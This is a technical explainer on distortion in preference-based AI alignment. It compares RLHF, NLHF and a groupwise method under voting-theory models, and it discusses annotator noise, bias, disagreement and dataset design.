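### How a KL limit exposes errors in the reward

That difference is modest, but a much larger one appears when the KL constraint prevents the policy from reaching the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with three kinds of output. The version below has β = 6.9, so annotators choose the worst possible output over the best once in a thousand comparisons.

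| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.145 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.143 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Almost everything in the comparison pool is a near-copy of c, so the Borda scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how each does against c.

Annotators in the large group nearly always choose c. They pick a over c 0.27% of the time and b over c 0.10% of the time, so their real preference for a over b puts a less than 0.2 percentage points ahead of b in the vote against c. The small group is indifferent between a and c but chooses b over c almost every time. It makes up only 1% of annotators, but its votes favor b over a by half a percentage point. In total, b gets 1.10% of the vote against c, and a gets 0.77%.

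The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a is worth 14 times as much on average and wins 72% of their direct comparisons. Those comparisons are too rare in the data to correct the error. The error would not matter in an election, because c has the highest score and wins.

In training it can matter a great deal. Suppose the reference policy writes a and b about half the time each and almost never writes c, and the KL limit is 1. Moving all the probability to a or to b uses 0.69 of that limit. If the reference policy gave c a probability of 10^−868, roughly the level the proof requires at this β, raising c to even 1% would require a KL of about 20. The trained policy can therefore put substantial probability only on a and b, and RLHF favors b.

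Gölz and colleagues set the small group's share at 10/(10 + e^β) and the large group's utility for a at 1/β. The ratio of a's average utility to b's is then e^β/(10β), which grows exponentially in β.

| How often the worst output beats the best | β | Small group | RLHF's ratio in this example | Ceiling for Borda in an election | Ceiling for NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.2% | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
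| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.0% | 14 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.1% | 109 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

The example looks harmless at β = 4.6 only because the formula for the group sizes was chosen to keep the proof simple. If the small group is 4% instead of 9.2%, b still gets the higher reward and the ratio is 5.2, which is above the upper bound for Borda in an election.

Borda's distortion bound doesn't prevent this because its proof relies on the winner having at least an average score. A KL limit can force a choice between two outputs near the bottom of the order, where neither is guaranteed such a score. The bound for Borda as a voting rule therefore doesn't carry over to RLHF as a training method. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, since it produces the same policies in this analysis.

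NLHF handles the example correctly. Neither player can give c much probability, so the game is effectively a contest between a and b, which a wins.

### Majority labels can fail when everyone agrees

Copeland also gets this example right, because a beats b in a direct vote. Its guarantee is stronger than Borda's in one respect, since the two-step argument behind Copeland's ceiling applies to any two outputs in the Copeland order, not only to the winner. At β = 4.6, the higher-ranked of two outputs always has at least 1/4.69 of the lower one's average utility.

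But a constrained policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, as Gölz and colleagues note in explaining why RLHF's distortion is hard to calculate. Majority labels discard information about size. The following example, not from their paper, shows how much harm this can do.

Suppose all annotators agree that output x is worth 1, y is worth 0.001 and z is worth 0. The reference policy produces x one time in a million and splits the rest evenly between y and z, and the KL limit is 0.3. The majority labels rank x above y and y above z. With the regulariser used earlier, the rewards are 1.76, 0 and −1.76, so moving from z to y raises the reward as much as moving from y to x.

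Training then uses nearly all of the KL limit to move probability from z to y, which is easy because both are common. Output y rises to 87%, x stays at about one in 90,000, and the average utility is 0.0009. A policy that used the same limit to raise x could bring x to 3.2% and the average utility to 0.032, about 37 times as high. As the utility of y approaches zero, this ratio rises to about 2,800, and it is unbounded if x can also be arbitrarily rare in the reference policy.

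Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of 1 here. Annotators choose y over z only 50.1% of the time, so a reward model fitted to the individual votes correctly treats the two as almost equal. When the KL limit binds, taking majority votes before training can give a very poor result where ordinary RLHF gives a perfect one, even though the metric theorems seemed to favour majority votes when ballots are fairly accurate.

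### Comparing outputs in a chain

If developers don't draw the two outputs in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can grow without limit at a fixed β, even when every policy is permitted. Gölz and colleagues construct a long sequence of outputs in which a majority prefers each output to the one before it, even though average utility keeps falling.

There are three equal-sized groups, and the first output is worth 1/3 to each. At each step, the group that values the current output most gets nothing from the next one, while the other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what that group lost. At β = 4.6, the second output is worth 0 to one group and 0.49 to each of the others. It beats the first with 50.7% of the vote, although its average utility is 0.326, down from 0.333. By the seventh output, the average is 0.21.

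If nearly all the comparisons are between neighbours in the sequence, the reward model learns to score each output above the one before it, and RLHF chooses the final output. The loss grows slowly with the number of outputs. Extending the construction at β = 4.6 gives a ratio of roughly 6 with 100 outputs and roughly 60 with 10,000. Developers who compared each new version of a model only with the previous version would collect data with this structure.

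The bound of 2.34 for NLHF still holds, because NLHF uses each pair's win rate and not how often the pair appears. But NLHF needs some comparisons between distant outputs. If developers never compared the first output with the last, the data would contain no direct evidence that the first was better.

### The reply: matched data and clipped rewards

In their exponential example, Gölz and colleagues draw the comparisons from a very different distribution than the reference policy. They leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, answers that question for a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before training the policy.

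Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give an output. For KL penalties in a range the paper treats as representative, the tight bound on distortion is proportional to β × B, up to logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Oko and colleagues conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not inherent to RLHF.

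*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* assumes for the matched case that developers draw both outputs in each comparison independently from the reference policy, that β is at least 1, and that the number of comparisons used to fit the reward goes to infinity. The usual pipeline described earlier meets the first condition when developers collect new comparisons of the model's own outputs, but not when they reuse comparisons of another model's outputs.

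The two papers are consistent. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, the logarithm of the probability ratio for c is at least 2e^β, or about 2,000 at β = 6.9. A bound proportional to β × B therefore allows an exponential loss, but only when the logarithm of the mismatch is itself exponentially large.

Truncation may also matter. In the example at β = 6.9, the fitted reward of b is 4.5 points below that of c, and the fitted reward of a is 4.9 points below it. If truncation raised both to the same floor, training would leave a and b equally likely, and the policy would achieve just over half the best available average utility instead of one fourteenth.

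The result is more reassuring if B is typically small. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But probability ratios multiply over the length of a text. If two models differ by only 0.1 per token in log-probability on a 500-token answer, B is at least 50. Two models that seem similar token by token can therefore be far apart by this measure, so a bound that grows with B guarantees little for long answers from another model.

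Even with matched data, RLHF has higher worst-case distortion than NLHF. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for ordinary RLHF still applies and approaches β when β is large, compared with β/2 for NLHF. A factor of two is a much weaker reason to change methods than an exponential gap, especially since NLHF needs good estimates for every pair. The guarantee for matched data assumes independent draws, so it does not rule out the failure with chains of comparisons.

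### Guarantees for overlapping groups

None of these bounds guarantees a good outcome for each group of users. Suppose half of the users value only one output and the other half value only another. Any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that can tell the two groups apart can give every user a utility of 1.

If the groups don't overlap, developers can run NLHF separately for each one. But real users belong to several groups at once, and treating every combination separately could mean up to 2^k training problems for k groups, and each problem would have little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proposes a method called GLHF that avoids this by keeping one policy and one weight for each group and serving each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. After each comparison, GLHF updates the policies and weights of that user's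 groups. The final model averages the mixtures from all the training rounds.

With enough data, the NLHF bound holds for every group, measured against the best single policy for that group. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so small groups need a larger total sample. The number of groups matters only logarithmically. No method can improve on the bound when group membership reveals nothing about preferences. When all members of a group share a favourite output and the KL limit permits a policy that always produces it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

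Developers still need to include the whole population as one of the groups. Suppose there are three equally common types of user, all of whom value only output A. One group contains the first and second types, and the other contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second type delivers half the available utility in each group but only a third in the whole population, so its distortion is 2 for each group and 3 overall.

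The paper's main experiment with human data used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from a public tasting survey. The researchers treated rescaled ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training set. The methods used these comparisons but not the ratings, which the researchers used to measure utility for people held out of training. The six overlapping groups were the full population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Policies could have a KL divergence of at most 0.5 from one that chose each coffee equally often.

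The table shows the highest distortion among the six groups, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Equal chances for each coffee, with no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with only the full population as a group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

GLHF's advantage over NLHF was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. The two methods that ignored groups raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-group result was better with no training than with either method. GLHF improved on no training by only 0.04.

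In the main runs, comparisons always followed the ratings, except in ties. This corresponds to an infinite β, where the theoretical bound is also infinite, so the low distortion in these runs does not test the bound. Distortion was similar with simulated noise at β = 4, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. GLHF chose which pairs to compare in the main runs, while NLHF received random pairs. When both used the same random pairs at β = 4, GLHF's distortion was 1.105, so choosing pairs explains little of the difference between the two methods.

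The formula for limited data guarantees very little at this scale. With about 3,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, it allows another policy to beat GLHF's by an average margin of up to 0.85 across the population, out of a possible 1. The measured results are much better than the guarantee.

The researchers chose the groups by judgment, using a reserved sample, and had already seen the coffee data. A second study used six answers to why the sky is blue, with ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 generated while playing sixteen personas. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. It was highest for the untrained policy, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and that policy gave them a third of its probability. These results support using information about groups, but neither study included RLHF, so they don't test whether NLHF's better worst-case bound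 makes it the better method on real preferences.

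## Whether annotators behave like voters at a distance from candidates

The metric bounds, unlike the utility bounds, apply only if an annotator's dislike of an output behaves like a distance, which is an empirical claim about people. Psychologists have modelled preferences this way since Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model in 1950. In this model, each person has an ideal point in the same space as the options and tends to prefer whichever option is closer to it. If one annotator's ideal answer is 100 words long and another's is 400, the first will usually choose a 120-word answer over a 380-word one, and the second will usually choose the 380-word one.

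### Learning ideal points from comparisons

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a method for training personalised reward models, applies this idea to AI outputs. It starts from the numerical representation that an existing model gives a prompt and an output. A small neural network maps these representations into a new space, where the distance between two outputs should match how similar people find them. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share. The probability that a user prefers one output to another depends on the difference between the outputs' squared distances from that ideal point. Training fits the network, the prototypes and the weights together. For a new user, PAL estimates only the weights, which it can do from a few comparisons.

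A second version lets the ideal point vary with the prompt and compares vectors by angle. It is still an ideal-point model, because the output vectors all have the same length and a smaller angle from the user's vector therefore means a shorter distance. On a set of Reddit summaries, it predicted 92.8% of the choices of users in the training data, and 91.6% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each. Ordinary direct preference optimisation achieved 58.9% and 55.4%. However, the labels in this test came from the length of the summaries, with a majority of users preferring longer ones and a minority shorter ones, so PAL recovered a disagreement that already lay along a single dimension.

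PAL gained much less from real choices. An earlier version of the paper, also called *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), used the choices of the workers who had compared the summaries. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so letting workers have different ideal points made almost no difference.

Chen, Rege and colleagues attribute this to how developers collect data. The team that built the summary dataset kept only the workers whose answers matched its own often enough. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of comparisons between generated images, different users gave the same answer on 94% of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user judged. Strict instructions may remove the differences that an ideal-point model could learn. That would explain why PAL found no separate ideal points in the summary data, but it doesn't show that the workers had such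 differences.

PAL's squared distances also differ from the costs in the metric theorems because they can violate the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. With squared distances as costs, a noiseless majority vote between two outputs can have a distortion of 5.83, compared with 3 for ordinary distances.

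If ordinary distances are the costs instead, PAL's geometry matches what the metric bounds assume, but its noise model doesn't, because its choice probabilities aren't scale-free. PAL's results therefore offer some support for a shared space, but not for the noise model behind the bounds.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey of the field, connects PAL to a long tradition of ideal-point models in political science and psychometrics. Some newer methods model differences between users without using distances. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) gives each user an unknown reward function and estimates it from a small set of that user's comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) represents each user by a vector, which a neural network combines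 with the prompt and output to calculate a reward. Both methods are compatible with the utility model, but they don't support the metric model because neither needs rewards to obey the triangle inequality.

### Shared standards and different values

The distance model can also represent quality on which everyone agrees. For example, an output containing code that doesn't run is far from every annotator. More generally, adding a quality penalty that is the same for every annotator to a distance that reflects personal taste can still give a distance.

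People's stated priorities suggest such a mixture. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from a language model. Participants rated the importance of each quality from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

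In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) come close to mapping people's positions. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. One response was balanced, two came from opposite ends of a dimension of values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

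The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Ideal points would produce a pattern like this. But the researchers chose the dimensions in advance and selected responses to vary along them, and a person's average position doesn't show that their individual choices follow from it.

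### A test for distances

Let c(i, x) be annotator i's cost for output x. Costs can be distances only if, for all annotators i and j and all outputs x and y,

c(i, x) ≤ c(i, y) + c(j, y) + c(j, x).

The right-hand side is the length of a route from i to x through y and then j, which cannot be shorter than the direct distance. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy this inequality can be distances between annotators and outputs, because the shortest route between two annotators or two outputs can define the missing distance between them.

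Suppose an expert likes y but spots an error in x, with a disutility of 0.1 for y and 1 for x. A novice misses the error and likes both outputs, with a disutility of 0.1 for each. These values can't be distances, because the expert would then be at most 0.3 from x, going through y and the novice. If both annotators are close to y, they must be close to each other, so x can't be close to only one of them.

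This can break the metric bounds. Suppose 63% of annotators are novices who slightly prefer x for its confident tone, with costs of 0.05 for x and 0.1 for y, while the rest are experts with the costs above. At θ = 2, x wins with 51% of the vote, although its average cost is four times that of y. If the costs were true distances, this ratio could not exceed 1.41. As the experts' cost for the error grows, x still wins and the ratio grows without limit.

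Adding a large enough constant to every cost always fixes a failure of the test, because costs pass if none is more than three times another. In the first example, adding 0.35 is enough. The expert's costs become 1.35 and 0.45, the novice's both become 0.45, and the direct distance equals the length of the detour. This doesn't change anyone's order of preference or the differences between their costs.

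But the constant changes the ratios, which determine both the distortion and the noise in the metric model. At θ = 2, the expert chose y 99% of the time under the original costs but chooses it only 90% of the time under the new ones. Restoring 99% requires a θ of about 4.2. At that θ, the ceiling on Copeland's distortion is above 3.39 instead of 2, and Borda's distortion grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of outputs. The distance assumption can therefore fit experts who are nearly certain about errors that others miss, but the guarantees are weaker.

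The utility bounds don't depend on the test, so they still hold in the example if the error really doesn't affect the novice. If the error harms the novice but the novice doesn't notice, x has a high true cost for both people, and the costs may well be distances. But the novice's choices then don't depend on the true cost, so neither noise model describes them. A majority of novices could then elect an output that is worthless to everyone, and both kinds of bound would fail.

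### Why annotators disagree

How often such errors matter depends on what annotators disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of human comparisons between responses. In MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores.

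Excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

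Three of the researchers then classified the causes of disagreement in 50 divided pairs from each dataset. The table shows the most common causes. A pair can have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
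| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The classification is only moderately reliable, since kappa among the three researchers was just under 0.6. Most of the causes fit the distance model well. Length, complexity and format can each be a dimension on which annotators' ideals differ, and two readings of an unclear prompt can give annotators different positions. Errors are the main exception. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that annotators may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters, and either can produce the pattern in the expert and novice example.

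These figures don't show how often costs fail the four-distance test, because the test depends on the strength of each preference. HelpSteer2's individual scores could help, but the answer depends on which score counts as zero distance. Suppose one annotator gives x a score of 1 and y a score of 5, while another gives both a 5. If cost is 6 minus the score, the costs fail the test because the first annotator's cost for x is 5 and the other three costs add up to only 3. If cost is 7 minus the score, they pass because both amounts are 6.

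Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's label instead of a majority vote. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to every vote should match each response's average win rate. A trained model that must generalise to new prompts may not, which makes either kind of bound less useful.

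### Differences in care

Goyal and Sarmasarkar use the same θ for every voter, and Gölz and colleagues use the same β for every annotator. Real annotators probably vary more. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared human choices in two safety datasets with explicit principles for judging responses. They found that annotators prioritized the principles differently and often interpreted them arbitrarily. PAL's formula allows each user a separate curve linking distance to choice, so an ideal-point model doesn't have to assume that everyone is equally careful.

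Moderate differences between annotators have little effect. If θ varies from 2 to 4 across annotators, a short calculation gives a worst ratio of 1.84 in a two-output vote, the same as if everyone had a θ of 4. In the utility model, the limit for a two-output vote rises from 2.34 to 2.87 if the most careful annotators choose the worst output over the best 1% of the time and the least careful do so 10% of the time.

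Both bounds can fail when some annotators answer at random. Suppose 90% of annotators strongly prefer X but answer at random, while the other 10% strongly prefer W and answer carefully. W wins with about 55% of the vote, although X is about nine times as good by either measure. A larger careless group would make the ratio larger.

Developers can screen out careless annotators without rewarding conformity. For their Community Alignment dataset, for example, Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained annotators, tested their attention and reviewed their written explanations. Keeping only people who agree with the researchers, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their Reddit summaries, may also remove careful people with different preferences.

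### Bias towards length, format and flattery

Independent errors cancel out in a large electorate, but shared biases do not. Kirk and colleagues looked for these biases in participants' ratings of live responses from 21 language models. Responses scored higher when they were longer, used numbered points or ended with a question, and lower when they contained line breaks, refusals or phrases such as "As an AI".

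These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. But the models were told to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so length may matter more in ordinary use. A small effect on individual scores can also decide a close vote if it always favours the same kind of output.

Suppose annotators choose a long answer over an equally good short one 75% of the time. At θ = 2, this bias raises the worst-case ratio in a two-output vote from 1.41 to 2. If every answer is either long or short, the bias also raises Copeland's upper bound from 2 to 2.83. The effect is limited because an annotator very close to the short answer will still choose it almost every time.

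The utility bounds are more fragile here. At β = 4.6, a long answer worth nothing to anyone wins 51% of the vote against a short answer worth 0.23 to everyone. The ratio of their values is infinite, although the loss is only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flattery would have the same effect if it won votes without making an answer more useful.

Calling a preference for length a bias requires a judgment about welfare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about how much detail they want. Some of them may be better off with longer answers. Kirk and colleagues note that preferences can conflict with people's interests, as when participants want human-like models despite evidence of harm. Comparisons alone can't show whether a popular feature helps people.

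### Mistakes by annotators with clear preferences

In the metric model, annotators almost never make mistakes about outputs very close to them. At θ = 2, an annotator at distances of 0.01 and 1 from two outputs chooses the nearer one 99.99% of the time, and an annotator at distance zero from one of them always chooses it. Real annotators sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button. The utility model allows for more of these mistakes, since at β = 4.6 even annotators with the strongest possible preference choose the output they like less 1% of the time.

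If every annotator submits a completely random ranking 10% of the time, every expected margin between candidates under Copeland, Borda and Plurality shrinks by the same proportion. In a large enough election, each rule still chooses the winner it would have chosen without the random rankings, so the rules' bounds don't change.

Random Dictator has no such protection, because a single random ballot can decide the result. If every annotator is exactly at X, the best possible cost is zero, so any chance of choosing another output makes the distortion infinite, even with only two outputs. In the utility model, random ballots can reduce Random Dictator's average utility by at most a tenth. This failure therefore seriously weakens only Random Dictator's metric bound, and it strengthens the case for rules that count many votes.

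### Choices that depend on the other outputs

Both noise models assume that the probability of ranking one candidate above another does not depend on which other candidates are present, but an annotator's choice between two outputs may depend on what else is shown. Suppose annotators split evenly between P and Q when they see only those two. Adding a worse version of P might make P look better, so that 60% rank it above Q. No fixed set of distances or utilities can produce both the even split and the 60% under either noise model, so neither set of bounds would apply.

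Comparing outputs only in pairs removes the third option, but annotators may still judge each pair by a different standard. Someone might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone and C over A for brevity. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that human preferences form such cycles. Their paper surveys training methods and offers no measurements, so it doesn't show how common these cycles are.

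Nash learning still works when preferences are cyclic, but its welfare guarantee depends on the utility model. If an annotator's usual choices form a cycle, no utilities can explain them, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The choice of outputs can also hide preferences without changing how annotators compare the outputs they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on the prompts from their survey and found that the English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Averaged across models, 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

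In training experiments on these dimensions, the wider range of responses raised fine-tuned models' win rates over the original models from near chance to around 70–90%. This shows that a wider range makes preferences easier to learn, but an AI judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiments didn't test whether people liked the results more.

Both kinds of bound still hold when the set of responses is narrow, but they are less useful. If every available response reflects secular values, a rule can have a distortion of 1 and still give people with traditional values nothing they want.

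### Strategic answers

An annotator can also misreport deliberately to change the result. In the earlier five-annotator example, Borda chooses B. If the three annotators who rank A first pretend to prefer C to B, A wins with 6 points, while C gets 5 and B gets 4. The metric and utility bounds both assume that annotators try to answer honestly, so such misreporting can undermine them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules, including Random Dictator, under which nobody gains by lying when utilities are linear in fixed features. Under Random Dictator, an annotator's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then their best choice is to name their true favourite. This incentive to vote honestly favours Random Dictator, but distortion bounds don't include it. Another option is a separate vote on each choice the deployed model will face. That rule counts only which side each person takes, so exaggerating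 the strength of a preference achieves nothing.

Paid annotators rarely have much reason to manipulate the model in this way, since each contributes a tiny share of the data and may never use the model. They may have a stronger reason to please their employer. If developers keep only workers who agree with them, a worker can keep the job by guessing the developers' preferences. The resulting data will show high agreement but may reveal little about the workers' own preferences.

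### Annotators who aren't the users

Even honest and careful annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. Kirk and colleagues tested how much this matters by having different groups rate language models and treating each group's highest-rated model as its choice for the whole population. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, and groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over.

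Smaller random groups were more likely to choose a model with lower average welfare. In the United States, groups of men chose worse models for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of white people appeared to choose better models than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white. Participants usually compared four models in a conversation, and even the model that Americans most often rated highest came first only 45% of the time.

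Both kinds of bound weaken when the mix of annotators differs from the mix of users. Suppose each type of person's share of the annotators is between half and twice their share of the users. An output's average cost or utility among annotators is then within a factor of 2 of its average among users. This applies to both the chosen output and the best one, so distortion for users is at most four times the bound for annotators. Copeland's upper bound at θ = 2, for example, rises from 2 to 8. If some users have no counterparts among the annotators, there is no limit on distortion for users.

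Reweighting annotators to match the users would restore the original bounds in a large sample if the weights capture the differences that affect preferences. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators, including 2,215 in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, while the older HH dataset used 115. Balancing by these characteristics helps, but people who share them can still want very different answers.

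## What changes with few annotators, short rankings and ordinary data

The voting theorems describe an election with a very large number of voters, n, who each rank every candidate. A preference dataset is more like thousands of tiny elections, one for each prompt, many with a single voter.

### How many people judge each prompt

For InstructGPT, a 2022 model that made RLHF widely known, OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine outputs per prompt. Developers now often ask for less. Zhang, Milli and colleagues say annotators usually choose one favourite from at most four responses. On the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), users write their own prompts and choose the better of two responses (*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 2026).

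Few datasets keep several people's separate answers to the same prompt, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). One is MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts annotate each pair. Community Alignment is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons, but only 2,582 of its response sets have ten or more annotators.

OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an election. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt, for up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 participants per prompt.

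| Dataset | Outputs compared at once | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 2 | 1 |
| PRISM | 4 at first, then 2 | 1 |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 |
| Community Alignment | Up to 4 | At least 10 for 2,582 sets of responses |
| CoVal | 4 | About 17 |

### When the rules can't disagree

With one annotator, Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Random Dictator all choose that annotator's favourite. If the annotator is drawn at random from the model's users, all four rules are equivalent to Random Dictator over those users. The upper bound of 2 on Copeland's distortion at θ = 2 then no longer applies. With four outputs, every rule's distortion is between 2.5 and 3.7, by the bounds given earlier for Random Dictator.

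With two outputs, Plurality, Borda and Copeland are all majority vote, so only Random Dictator can choose differently.

Copeland and Borda also agree whenever there are only two annotators, because both rules then score a 2–0 win twice as high as a 1–1 tie. With three outputs, the two rules can choose different outright winners only if there are at least five annotators, as they do in the earlier example. With four outputs, three annotators are enough. If two of them rank the outputs A, B, C, D and the third ranks them B, C, D, A, Copeland chooses A, while Borda chooses B by 7 points to 6.

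No single prompt in LMArena, PRISM or MultiPref can therefore show a difference between Copeland and Borda. CoVal's prompts can.

Small panels also lose the benefit of averaging. Suppose 55% of the population prefers the better of two outputs. A random panel of four people chooses it 39% of the time, ties 37% of the time and chooses the worse one 24% of the time. A panel of 17 chooses the better one about 66% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 does so 99.9% of the time.

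Some of the theorems' examples need far more votes than that. In the utility example where only 1% of voters care about the result, the best output wins each contest with about 50.5% of the vote, so a pair would need roughly 40,000 votes for the majority to be right 98% of the time.

### Recording only favourites turns Borda into Plurality

The common choose-one format also affects the voting rule. Suppose several annotators each choose a favourite from the same four outputs, and developers record each choice as three wins for the favourite, one over each other output. If a(x) is the number of annotators who choose x, the data contain a(x) + a(y) comparisons between x and y, and x wins a(x) of them.

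The Bradley-Terry model fits these shares exactly if each output's strength is a(x), which makes its reward log a(x). The standard loss therefore ranks outputs by first choices, as Plurality does. If the reference policy gives the outputs equal probabilities and λ is 1, the trained policy produces each output as often as annotators chose it, as Random Dictator does.

In the earlier five-annotator example, full rankings give B the highest reward. If developers record only favourites, A's reward is 0.41 above B's, because the data no longer include everyone's preference for B over C. Recording only favourites saves annotators' time, but it replaces a rule that does fairly well in both noise models with one vulnerable to vote splitting.

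### Pooling across prompts

A reward model scores outputs by shared features, so one annotator's answer about one prompt affects the scores of outputs for other prompts, and the prompts are not separate elections.

Suppose every prompt has one annotator, who compares a long answer with a short one. Suppose also that 70% of the prompts ask for an explanation, and that 80% of people prefer the long answer for these. The rest ask for a single fact, and only 10% of people prefer the long answer for those. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it can learn which answer most people prefer for each kind, even though each prompt has only one vote.

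If the reward model's features don't distinguish factual prompts from the others, the model is fitted to the overall result, in which the long answer wins 59% of the time. It then scores long answers higher on every prompt, even though 90% of people prefer the shorter answer on the factual ones. The features therefore determine which annotators' votes are pooled.

The metric and utility bounds don't cover this step, because they treat each prompt as an election with its own votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't annotators. Dong and colleagues note that most work applying social choice to RLHF assumes a fixed, finite set of responses.

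Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a more encouraging result about pooling. They use the linear model described earlier, with each person's weights the same for every prompt. If developers sample enough people and can choose which outputs to compare, one comparison per person is enough to find an output whose average utility is close to the highest possible.

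Suppose each person compares two outputs whose features differ by a vector q, with the direction of q chosen at random for each person. We record q if the person prefers the first output and −q otherwise. For someone with weights w, the average record points in the direction of w, because the random directions are symmetric around w. Averaging the records over many people therefore gives the direction of the population's average weights, which is all developers need to compare outputs by average utility.

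This works because Ge and colleagues assume that every person's weight vector has the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anyone else. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that without such an assumption, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. The result also needs comparisons in every direction of the feature space, which ordinary samples from a language model are unlikely to provide. The guarantee is for a purpose-built method and doesn't rank the four voting rules.

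### Which outputs m counts

In RLHF, the number of candidates, m, could count at least three things: the K outputs that one annotator sees, all the outputs that annotators compare for a prompt, or the practically unlimited set of outputs that the policy could write. If 25 annotators each rank four outputs that no other annotator sees for the same prompt, K is 4 and the total number of outputs compared is 100.

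| Result in the metric model | Outputs that count towards m |
|---|---|
| Random Dictator's growth, at least m^(1/θ) | The K on one ballot |
| Plurality's linear growth from vote splitting | The K on one ballot |
| Borda's growth, m^(1 − 2/θ) for θ above 2 | All outputs compared for the prompt |
| Copeland's constant ceiling | All outputs compared for the prompt, with no growth |

If each ballot ranks four outputs (K = 4), the best output has only three unlikely winners to beat under Random Dictator. But the distortion guarantee covers only the four outputs on the chosen ballot. If those four are drawn at random from 100, the best output is missing from the ballot 96% of the time. Random Dictator's distortion over all 100 outputs can then be arbitrarily large when everyone is very close to the best output and far from the rest.

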